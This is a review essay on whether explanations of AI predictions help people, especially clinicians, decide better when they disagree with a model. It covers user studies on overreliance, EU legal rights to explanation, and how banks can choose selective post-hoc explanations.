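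Doctors already treat laboratory tests this way. They know the chemistry behind a test in general but can't explain any individual result, as Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units about software that predicts when a patient will get worse. They concluded that explanations are often unnecessary for simple decisions such as allocating beds, ordering routine blood tests or giving pain relief. Explanations also matter less once clinicians have seen a tool perform well for some time.

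But even a well-tested model sometimes makes mistakes, so a user who suspects that a particular prediction is wrong has a reason to ask for an explanation.

### Choosing between two judgements

Suppose a doctor thinks a growth is harmless, but a classifier labels it malignant, and she has to decide whether to order a biopsy. With only the two verdicts, she can compare her track record with the classifier's, but that comparison is the same for every patient. An explanation could give her reasons specific to this patient for accepting or rejecting the classifier's label.

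An explanation might show that the classifier relied on a pen mark next to the growth, which would give the doctor a reason to ignore its prediction. If it shows that the classifier relied on an irregular edge she had overlooked, she might change her mind. It might also show that the classifier lacked information she has. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model trained on features such as age and blood pressure. Its explanation may give age as the reason for a diagnosis when the real cause is smoking, which isn't in the data. A doctor who knows whether the patient smokes can take that into account.

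Amann and colleagues argue that in medicine, explanations help settle disagreements between doctor and model, whichever is wrong, because the doctor can check whether the model's reasons make clinical sense. Without reasons, they argue, it is unclear how she could tell whether a black box deserves her deference. She might follow it just to avoid being blamed if she overruled it and turned out to be wrong.

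Amann and colleagues point out, however, that explanations help mostly with systematic errors, which come from bias, for instance when the training data don't represent some group of patients. They describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that was very good at identifying high-risk patients from X-rays. Its performance collapsed at other hospitals because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for intensive care patients. An explanation that highlighted traces of the machine would have exposed this error, and a doctor who had seen it once would know to look for it again.

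Random errors come from noise in the data and usually leave no such trace. A patient with every sign of a good recovery may still die of a rare complication. The explanation for the wrong prediction would list the same sensible reasons as the explanations for thousands of correct ones. So if a doctor had a justified bad feeling about this patient, a good explanation might lead her to dismiss it. A recording error in the patient's own file is sometimes an exception. If the explanation gives a weight of 30 kilograms as the main reason, anyone who has met the patient can see the mistake.

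### How much could an explanation add?

Suppose the doctor is right in 70% of yes-or-no cases and the classifier in 85%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the doctor does no worse on the cases that the classifier gets wrong. The cases then divide as follows:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 59.5% | 10.5% |
| **Doctor wrong** | 25.5% | 4.5% |

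The doctor and the classifier disagree in 36% of cases, made up of 25.5% where the classifier is right and 10.5% where the doctor is right. The classifier is therefore right in 71% of disagreements. If the doctor always follows it, she is right 85% of the time. If she could tell who was right in every disagreement, she would be right in those 36% of cases plus the 59.5% where both are right, or 95.5% in total. The best possible explanation could therefore add 10.5 percentage points.

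Any real explanation will sort them imperfectly. Let s be the share of the classifier's errors that she overrules, counting only disagreements, and let f be the share of its correct predictions that she overrules. Her accuracy is

85% + 10.5% × s − 25.5% × f

This is above 85% only if s is more than about 2.4 times f. If explanations lead her to overrule half of the errors and a tenth of the correct predictions, she reaches 87.7%. If she overrules half of the errors and a quarter of the correct predictions, she reaches 83.9%. She would be more accurate if she always followed the classifier, even though the explanations make her twice as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right.

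The result is different if the doctor would otherwise have relied only on her own judgment, which is 70% accurate. An explanation that merely persuades her to always follow the classifier then raises her accuracy to 85%. But it doesn't help her tell good predictions from bad ones, and showing her the two accuracy figures might have had the same effect.

Errors are rarely independent in practice, since some cases are hard for everyone. In the extreme case, the doctor is wrong whenever the classifier is. They then disagree in only 15% of cases and the classifier is right in all of them, so no explanation can improve on always following it. If their errors never coincide, they disagree in 45% of cases, and the doctor would be right every time if she always knew which of them was right. Explanations can therefore help most when the person and the model make different mistakes. They can also help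 more easily when the two are equally accurate. If both are right 85% of the time, each is right in half of the disagreements, so anything that makes the doctor even slightly more likely to overrule errors than correct predictions raises her accuracy above 85%.

Other information can also help users judge whether they or the model is more likely to be right when they disagree. Cherkassky and Dhar's transplant model, for example, was wrong much more often when it predicted death than when it predicted survival, so a doctor who disagrees with the model has more reason to trust her own judgement when it predicts death. Six of the 14 clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed asked for some indication of how certain the prediction was or how it might be biased.

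Reading explanations only after a disagreement also has a drawback, because the doctor will never look into the cases where she and the classifier make the same mistake. They agree in 64% of all cases and agree on the wrong answer in 4.5%, which is about one agreement in 14. Whether it is worth reading 14 explanations for a chance of catching one error depends on how serious the error would be.

### Do people ask for explanations when they disagree?

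*Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues that people without AI expertise usually want an explanation of a particular prediction because it surprised them. It adds that a good explanation should then help them find where their reasoning differed from the model's.

Several studies support the link between surprise and wanting an explanation. Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, showed people a text classifier's outputs and asked what explanation they would like. When the output was what they expected, most wanted none, and the rest mainly wanted to know which features of the text had led to it. When the output was unexpected, their preferences varied much more. People who chose from a list agreed with each other less than they did about expected outputs, while people who answered in their own words slightly favoured an explanation of how the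 classifier worked internally. So surprise seems to predict whether people want an explanation better than it predicts which one they want.

Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users’ Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, tested an explanation designed for surprised users. Their 83 participants guessed an outcome, saw a decision tree's prediction, and then rated two explanations of it side by side. The basic explanation followed the path through the tree, and the contrastive one also addressed a reason to expect a different outcome. In one example, a family that already has good childcare applies to a childcare centre. The contrastive explanation is that children with good current childcare are usually much more likely to go on the waiting list (54%) than to get priority (11%), but those of average health whose parents have demanding jobs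 are almost certain to get priority.

In a second task, participants predicted whether customers would leave a phone company. When the tree's prediction differed from their guess, they rated the contrastive explanation as more complete than the basic one (3.35 against 2.72 on a five-point scale) and were more willing to act on the prediction when given it (3.25 against 2.83). When the prediction matched their guess, neither difference was significant. In the childcare task, participants preferred the contrastive explanation either way. They found more irrelevant or misleading material in it than in the basic one, but only when they had expected the prediction. Maruf and colleagues didn't test whether participants made better decisions, and greater willingness to act on a surprising prediction is good only if the prediction is right.

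A participant in one study of HIV care workers described something similar. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 workers in South Carolina a mock-up of a program that estimates the risk that treatment will stop controlling the virus. The mock-up included LIME explanations for three invented patients. This participant said they would open the explanation if the program rated a patient as high risk and they would have said moderate or low. If the ratings matched, they doubted they would click on it. The response clearly illustrates the view that users need explanations when they disagree with a classifier, but it comes from one person looking at a static picture.

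Others in the study wanted explanations to help them decide what to do next. One clinician said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, that would be the first thing to fix. Even a doctor who accepts that a patient is at high risk still has to choose a remedy. But a LIME explanation only shows what the model's output depends on. If patients without transport also tend to be poor or isolated, a bus pass may lower the model's estimate without helping the patient much.

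People aren't always satisfied when a program agrees with them, either. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows the development of a program that estimates the risk of cerebral palsy. The developers showed Hanne, a clinician, a risk score of 1%, which matched the clinicians' own conclusion, but she looked troubled and wanted to compare her judgement with the program's. For another patient, the program gave a risk of 8% and indicated that the risk was higher in the last 30 seconds of the recording. Hanne and a colleague went straight to that part and checked it against what they could see. Knowing where to look helped them repeat the assessment themselves, whereas the developers had assumed that clinicians wanted technical explanations of the program's inner workings.

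Whether people ask for an explanation is an imperfect guide to whether they need one. Harvard's D3 institute describes an experiment in which participants decided which of two unemployed borrowers would get a real, interest-free loan of $10,000. About 80% chose to see a model's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see how the model had arrived at them. The study concluded that when money and fairness conflict, people avoid information that would make them face the conflict. A loan officer might therefore decline an explanation because it could reveal unfairness, which is why the borrower needs it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people who do receive explanations may hardly read them, so the next section examines whether explanations improve decisions.

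### Is a reliable model enough?

Some philosophers argue that users don't need explanations if a model is reliable. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out three versions of this argument and replies to them.

Doctors have often used treatments successfully without knowing how they work, so Alex London (2019) sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. London argues that if doctors choose a less accurate tool because they can understand it, they harm patients' health by missing more diseases and sending more people for needless tests.

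Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) offer a theory of why a doctor may believe an output that nobody can explain. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A good test score isn't enough. In a later statement of the theory, Durán also counts how developers specified, coded and maintained the algorithm, and what experts know about the subject. Buijsman notes that a program rating people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this standard even if it tested well, because experts know that facial structure isn't a reliable sign of criminality.

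Maya Krishnan (2020) examines the reasons people give for wanting explanations. If they want justification for relying on a model, its reliability provides it. If they want to prevent discrimination, they can compare the model's outcomes for different groups without looking inside it. If they have to reconcile their own judgement with the model's, Krishnan thinks it is enough to know which features the model used.

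The comparison with medicine has drawn many replies. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. One objection they quote is that the results of drug trials generally carry over to ordinary practice, while a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. For example, a model for detecting eye disease in diabetics outperformed expert ophthalmologists in training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it couldn't grade. Another objection is that a doctor who prescribes lithium without knowing how it works still knows her reasons for prescribing it to a particular patient, and can notice if the patient is unlike those in the trials.

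Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can make the same check with a black box by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. This requires developers to disclose how they built the model, not to explain each output. Their reply seems right about the hospital in Thailand, where explaining predictions wouldn't have improved the lighting. It works less well for the Mount Sinai model, because a description of the patients in its training data wouldn't have revealed that it recognised the X-ray machine. But people discovered that problem by trying the model elsewhere, which is the kind of test London would recommend.

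Krishnan's suggestion about features is partly right too. A doctor can see from a list of inputs that the model had no data on a patient's smoking, but not that it combined the right features badly. Buijsman doubts the suggestion because, in several experiments, giving people scores for how much each feature mattered didn't make them rely on the model more sensibly, and a bare list is unlikely to do better. This evidence is also awkward for Buijsman, because such scores are among the most common post-hoc explanations. Buijsman replies that the scores didn't improve people's understanding of the models either, so we can learn little from the experiments about what real understanding would do.

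Buijsman agrees that outcomes are what matter, but mainly objects that an accurate model doesn't guarantee good ones. A person usually makes the final decision, and may use the model badly. In one study that Buijsman cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. When they disagreed with a model that was 86% accurate, they kept their own first answer 72% of the time. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with the help of a model. Those with an 85% accurate model did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. Buijsman argues that a good explanation could reduce both problems by making predictions easier to check.

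This shows that hospitals shouldn't judge a model by its accuracy alone, but not that they need explanations. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque model still leads to better results, there is no outcome-based objection to it. London could accept all of this and test the doctor and the model together. If doctors with the black box save more patients than doctors with an explainable model, the original argument still holds.

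Such a test might still miss benefits that take years to appear. When people can see the reasons for decisions, they can challenge faulty reasoning, and developers can make more targeted repairs. Some mistakes are easy to diagnose without an explanation. For example, Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, probably because of its shape and colour. Buijsman expects most mistakes to be more subtle, but admits that knowing the cause may not help much if developers can only retrain the model without being sure that this will fix the mistake.

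The other objection is that outcomes aren't all that matters. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to speak up for their own interests, which includes knowing the rules well enough to plan around them and get mistakes corrected. Seth Lazar argues that people who use AI to exercise power over others owe them an explanation, and that good results don't make that power legitimate. On these views, a bank owes refused applicants reasons even if its decisions are as accurate as they could be. Buijsman agrees, and adds that publishing a model's purpose, error rates and biases isn't enough, because applicants could use that information to object to the whole system but not to show that it got their own case wrong.

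Buijsman argues that people need an explanation of the decision, and that hospitals and banks can often provide one while still using opaque models if they keep the model out of the final step. One program for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of predicting whether the patient has it. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results that she understands. A health insurer uses a model to approve straightforward claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. An employee who rejects a claim can explain why, and people whose claims are approved seldom want an explanation.

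In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial, a radiologist and a model examined each image independently, and a patient went for further tests if either found something suspicious. Because this fixed rule settled disagreements, the radiologist didn't need an explanation to choose between the two judgements. The rule makes sense when a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary test, but it would work badly where both mistakes are equally serious. With the 70% and 85% figures from before, if half the patients have the disease and errors are equally common in both groups, the rule would catch 95.5% of the sick but flag 40.5% of the healthy.

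### When people contest a decision

A doctor and the company that supplies her software both want the right diagnosis. But a refused loan applicant's interests can conflict with the bank's, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal. European law gives the applicant some rights to information despite this conflict.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that make certain fully automated decisions about people to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 also gives people the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. The regulation explicitly mentions a right to an explanation only in a recital, a part of the preamble that isn't binding in the same way as the articles. When Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, lawyers were still arguing about whether such a right existed.

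The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

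Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on a model's output. It applies to many of the uses that the Act classes as high-risk, including credit scoring. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the model's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 for uses like credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its own date may not have moved, but it relies on the same definition of a high-risk system. It is therefore unclear how far applicants can rely on it before December 2027.

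Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can't serve their purpose under such laws. They distinguish cooperative situations, such as debugging or scientific research, from adversarial ones, in which the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposed interests. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, whereas a bank facing a possible complaint wants one that nobody can contest. The bank also has little reason to protect its reputation for honesty with an applicant it may never deal with again.

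The bank can choose among many true or defensible explanations, so it doesn't have to lie. It can pick the explanation method and its settings, and sometimes the population with which the method compares the applicant. It also controls the exact shape of the model's decision boundary. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one prediction and, like Krishna and colleagues, found that the methods disagreed.

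The refused loan applicant's Shapley values show how this could work. If few people in the comparison group have guarantors, the main reason for the refusal changes from the missing guarantor to the default. A bank that wants to avoid discussing why it favours people with wealthy relatives can choose such a group. An outside examiner couldn't call the explanation false, because the calculation would be correct.

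Counterfactual explanations give the bank a similar choice. It could truthfully tell her that a clean record would have led to approval, without mentioning that a guarantor, whom she might be able to find, would have too. Running the model again would confirm the statement but wouldn't reveal that the bank had left out the more useful answer. The bank could less easily withhold that answer if applicants could use the model to test changes themselves, such as adding a guarantor.

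Bordt and colleagues think regulators would achieve little by testing the explanations. With limited access, a regulator can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision. With enough access to do more, the regulator could test the decisions directly, for example by changing an applicant's gender and running the model again, and wouldn't need the bank's explanations. Bordt and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state what they hope explanations will achieve, since other measures may achieve it better. If lawmakers won't leave the bank any discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no alternative to banning the black box and requiring a transparent or otherwise restricted model.

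## Do explanations help people who disagree with a model?

Lawmakers might hope that explanations will help people who use models make better decisions. Suppose again that a doctor thinks a growth is harmless and a classifier labels it malignant. An explanation helps her if it makes her more likely to follow the classifier when it is right and to overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. Following a model when it is wrong is overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right is underreliance.

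People's accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether they rely on a model appropriately. As the previous section showed, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by persuading them to follow a model that is more accurate than they are. Researchers therefore also count how often people follow correct advice and how often they overrule wrong advice. If people follow more of the correct advice but overrule less of the wrong advice, they have probably just become more willing to follow the model.

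To study disagreement, many researchers use a two-step design. Participants look at a case and record a decision, then see the model's advice, sometimes with an explanation, and make a final decision. The researchers can then count how many people changed their minds when their first decision differed from the advice. If participants see the advice together with the case, researchers can't tell who changed their mind, because someone who gives the model's answer may have already agreed with it. But in the two-step design, people may become attached to their first decision once they have recorded it.

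### How often do people change their minds?

Laura Spillner and colleagues at the University of Bremen used this design in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. They analysed data from 283 people, who each predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, using a table of grades, family background and debts. The model was about 73% accurate. Some participants saw only its suggestion. Others also saw how much each feature had counted, shown as coloured highlights in the table, a bar chart or written text.

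Participants were right 65.5% of the time before they saw the model's suggestion and 72.3% of the time afterwards, but they could have done about as well by copying the model every time.

When the model disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched more often when it was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%), so they had some ability to tell the difference. These rates imply that the model was right in roughly 64 of every 100 disagreements. Participants ended up right in about 55, compared with 64 if they had always switched and 36 if they had never switched. They did worse than if they had always switched because they rejected more correct answers than wrong ones.

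Many participants hardly read the explanations. They spent about half as long (54%) on the final decision when the model agreed with them as when it didn't. As an attention test, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who saw it failed. Participants who decided within two seconds were no less accurate than those who took longer, which counts against the researchers' initial suspicion that those who failed weren't taking the task seriously. Everyone who took the attention test had already chosen the model's answer, so they had little reason to read on.

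How often people switched depended heavily on the format of the explanation. Compared with no explanation, a bar chart multiplied the odds of switching by 4.9 and a text explanation multiplied them by 6.5, while highlights had no significant effect. If 30% of people would switch without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 6.5 raises that to about 74%. The three formats presented the same kind of information, and the most persuasive ones didn't make people better at spotting errors.

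| Group | Switched when the model was right | Switched when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Texts persuaded people without AI experience almost equally often whether the model was right or wrong. The bar chart persuaded people with AI experience slightly more often when the model was wrong. These are exploratory results from small groups, and the estimate for texts is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 21.7). The bar charts and texts also came from a later round of the study that used a different model, so some of the difference may be due to the model's suggestions.

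*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer et al., 2023), the study of fake hotel reviews described in the previous section, also used the two-step design. Participants mostly kept their own answers, so underreliance was the bigger problem. Showing them which words had influenced the model made them more likely to switch to correct advice, and did not make them significantly less likely to keep their own correct answers. This is one of the better results for this kind of explanation.

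### More persuasion without better judgement

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, gave people explanations that should have exposed the model's errors. Their 218 participants read the CVs of six applicants for an office job and rated each applicant's suitability from 0% to 100%. They also saw an algorithm's score for each applicant, and three of the six scores were 40% too low while the others were accurate. Half the participants also got a bar chart showing how five features had affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. For example, the chart counted one applicant's above-average final grade and fluent English against her, an error participants could have spotted by comparing the chart with her CV.

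The charts didn't make the wrong scores more surprising to participants. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't. When the scores were accurate, the charts made no clear difference. The charts also made people feel they understood the algorithm better, with ratings rising from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale.

Many participants did notice the errors, since their ratings were on average 27 points away from the wrong scores, compared with 15 points away from the accurate ones. The evidence that the charts were harmful comes from an exploratory analysis, and Hunsicker and colleagues had planned to test a different hypothesis. Participants also saw the score before giving their own rating, so the number itself may have influenced them. Still, the result is a reason not to judge explanations by how much people feel they understand. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing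 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausibility from utility. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and has utility if it helps them do what they are trying to do.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. A language model assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some also saw the other two verdicts, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

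| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overruled wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Combined and partial verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Combined verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The group that saw the most information was the most accurate, but it also overruled the fewest of the model's errors. The differences between groups were almost exactly what we would see if some groups had just agreed with the model more often. Every group did worse than someone who always followed the model. Across groups, participants were more than twice as likely to introduce an error by overruling the model as to correct one.

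The partial verdicts were meant to help people find the model's mistakes, since a conflict between the verdict from the photographs and the one from the specifications might seem like a warning. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the combined verdict was equally accurate whether the partial ones agreed or not. Seeing the partial verdicts conflict had no effect on people's decisions, but when people saw them agree, they followed correct advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and overruled wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). They treated the agreement as confirmation, although both partial verdicts came from the same model, which was no more accurate on these cars when they agreed. Participants didn't record their own decision before seeing the model's advice, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a person disagrees with the model.

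Explaining a classifier through conversation can have a similar effect. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues described earlier, people relied too heavily on the classifier whether they used a dashboard of explanations or a scripted chat. Those who chatted with a language model overrelied on the classifier even more, even though they understood its features less well.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

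### Clinicians

Most participants in these experiments had no special training in what they were judging. Doctors have more knowledge to check an explanation against, and the results for them are somewhat better but conflicting.

Two dermatology studies by overlapping teams used a classifier that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. It detects signs that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns, and its explanations name these signs and outline them on the image. The explanations are therefore partly built into the model rather than purely post-hoc. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) had 116 clinicians diagnose images without help, then with the classifier's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and moles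 equal weight, was 66.2% without help, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation added.

The classifier's diagnosis helped the clinicians, but adding the explanation had no significant effect on their accuracy. The explanation raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the classifier by about 18%. They also agreed with the classifier's wrong diagnoses slightly more often (67.9% with the explanation, 63% without), though this difference could be due to chance.

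The later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find an improvement. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with the classifier's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The researchers suggest that the result differed because the new classifier was more accurate, it showed only the explanation it was most confident about, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every image.

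Some of the improvement may also come from seeing each image a second time, since the dermatologists saw it first without the explanation and later with it. The researchers think this is unlikely, because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but varying the order could have ruled it out.

Chanda and colleagues also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. Dermatologists fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the classifier, with or without an explanation. With the diagnosis alone, they averaged 14.2 points when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. When the classifier was wrong, however, there was no significant difference between the two conditions.

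In 2024, Weina Jin and colleagues got a result closer to that of the earlier dermatology study when 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with a model's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad map, which highlights the parts of the scan that most affect the prediction, raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant change. The model's accuracy was 88.0%. The surgeons improved mainly by changing their answers to match the model's. The maps didn't show which features in the highlighted parts had led to the prediction, so the surgeons had little basis for rejecting a wrong one.

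The largest benefit comes from explanations in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received either a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

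Some of this advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. This comparison isn't conclusive either, because it left out the cases where the formats gave different advice.

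Step-by-step reasoning apparently didn't increase overreliance. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis. With the ranked list, they gave GPT-4's wrong top answer in 63% to 80% of cases. One might have expected the list to make them more careful, since doctors often use such lists to keep alternatives in mind.

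None of these studies used a deliberately biased model. As the previous section explained, Amann and colleagues expect explanations to help mainly with systematic errors, such as a model's reliance on the type of X-ray machine. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 American clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw some predictions from normal models and others from models with a built-in bias, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted parts of the chest X-ray, which for the biased models could be unrelated to the disease.

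The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. A normal model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Explanations seemed to reduce the harm from biased models slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the harm remained even when clinicians could see that the model was relying on the wrong information.

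This is strong evidence against relying on highlighted images to expose bias, but it doesn't completely refute Amann and colleagues, because each clinician saw only a few biased predictions. A doctor who uses the same model for months has more chances to notice that it keeps highlighting the wrong thing.

### Why do the results differ?

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 participants, many of whom worked with machine learning, to guess either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or what profession an online biography described. Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases with a model's prediction while thinking aloud. For half of the cases, they also saw LIME weights for the features. For the rest, they saw the two most similar people in the training data, along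 with the model's predictions for them and the true answers. The researchers selected cases so that the model was right in ten of the 16.

Participants overruled the model for three kinds of reasons. Sometimes they had a strong feeling about the answer. One participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver because they knew that truck drivers can be well paid. Sometimes they thought the model had given a feature the wrong weight. Sometimes they saw a sign that the model was unreliable in that case, such as a wrong prediction for a similar person.

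| Share of correct decisions | No AI | Feature weights | Similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People who saw similar cases did better than they would have alone, and better than the model's 62.5%. Feature weights seemed to interfere with people's intuition. One participant said that highlighted words made them "think less". When the model was wrong, participants who had originally been right kept their answer only about 42% of the time with feature weights, compared with 50% for income and 75% for professions with similar cases.

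Showing similar people also gave a useful warning, because whenever the model had been wrong about both of them, its prediction for the new person was wrong too. Feature weights gave no equally clear warning. But when the model was right and people were wrong, similar cases persuaded them less often than feature weights did, at 67% compared with 71% for income and 58% compared with 72% for professions.

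Chen and colleagues treat their numbers as exploratory because the groups were small, and they deliberately included many errors. In another experiment, Xinru Wang and Ming Yin found that examples did less than feature weights to encourage appropriate reliance. The two studies used different tasks and different kinds of examples. Chen and colleagues' examples showed similar people's true incomes or professions. Unlike a list of feature weights, these gave participants new evidence about the world as well as about the model.

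The evidence is mixed on whether expertise explains the rest of the variation. In the 2024 dermatology study, clinicians with more experience examining skin images gained slightly more from explanations. The 2025 study measured experience in years instead and found no such link. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars were better at overruling wrong advice. But in the study of job applicants, recruiting experience did not significantly change the effect of explanations. AI experience made people less willing to follow the text explanations about students, including when the model was right.

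Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that explanations rarely help people do better than they or the model could alone, because most explanations don't let them check whether the model's answer is correct. If a program picks an exit from a maze, for example, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer, but if the program also draws the route, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. In maze experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), explanations reduced overreliance on the model when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check.

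Most explanations of classifiers don't let people check the answer as easily as a route through a maze does. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default, and the explanation gives her late payments as the main reason, the loan officer learns what affected the prediction but not whether she will default. This would explain why perfectly faithful explanations often fail to improve decisions. It also fits the radiologists' results, because the radiologists could compare at least some of the steps in GPT-4's reasoning with the scan.

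However, being able to check an answer isn't enough if people don't do it. People could check the charts of job applicants' features against the CVs, but those who saw the charts still stayed closer to the wrong scores. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people skip a check that takes more effort than it seems to be worth. The participants in the study of university students had little reason to read a long text when the model confirmed what they already thought.

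An explanation can even distract people from the case itself. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. People who could see exactly how the model calculated its estimate were less likely to notice and correct its large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model was a simple weighted sum and the explanation was completely accurate, but the extra numbers probably drew people's attention away from the apartment's odd features.

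### Can a different procedure help?

If people don't think hard enough about explanations, one remedy is to change when they see them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways to do this. People had to make their own decision before seeing the model's advice, wait for the advice, or click a button to get it. These procedures reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and explanation straight away, but participants liked them less and gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best.

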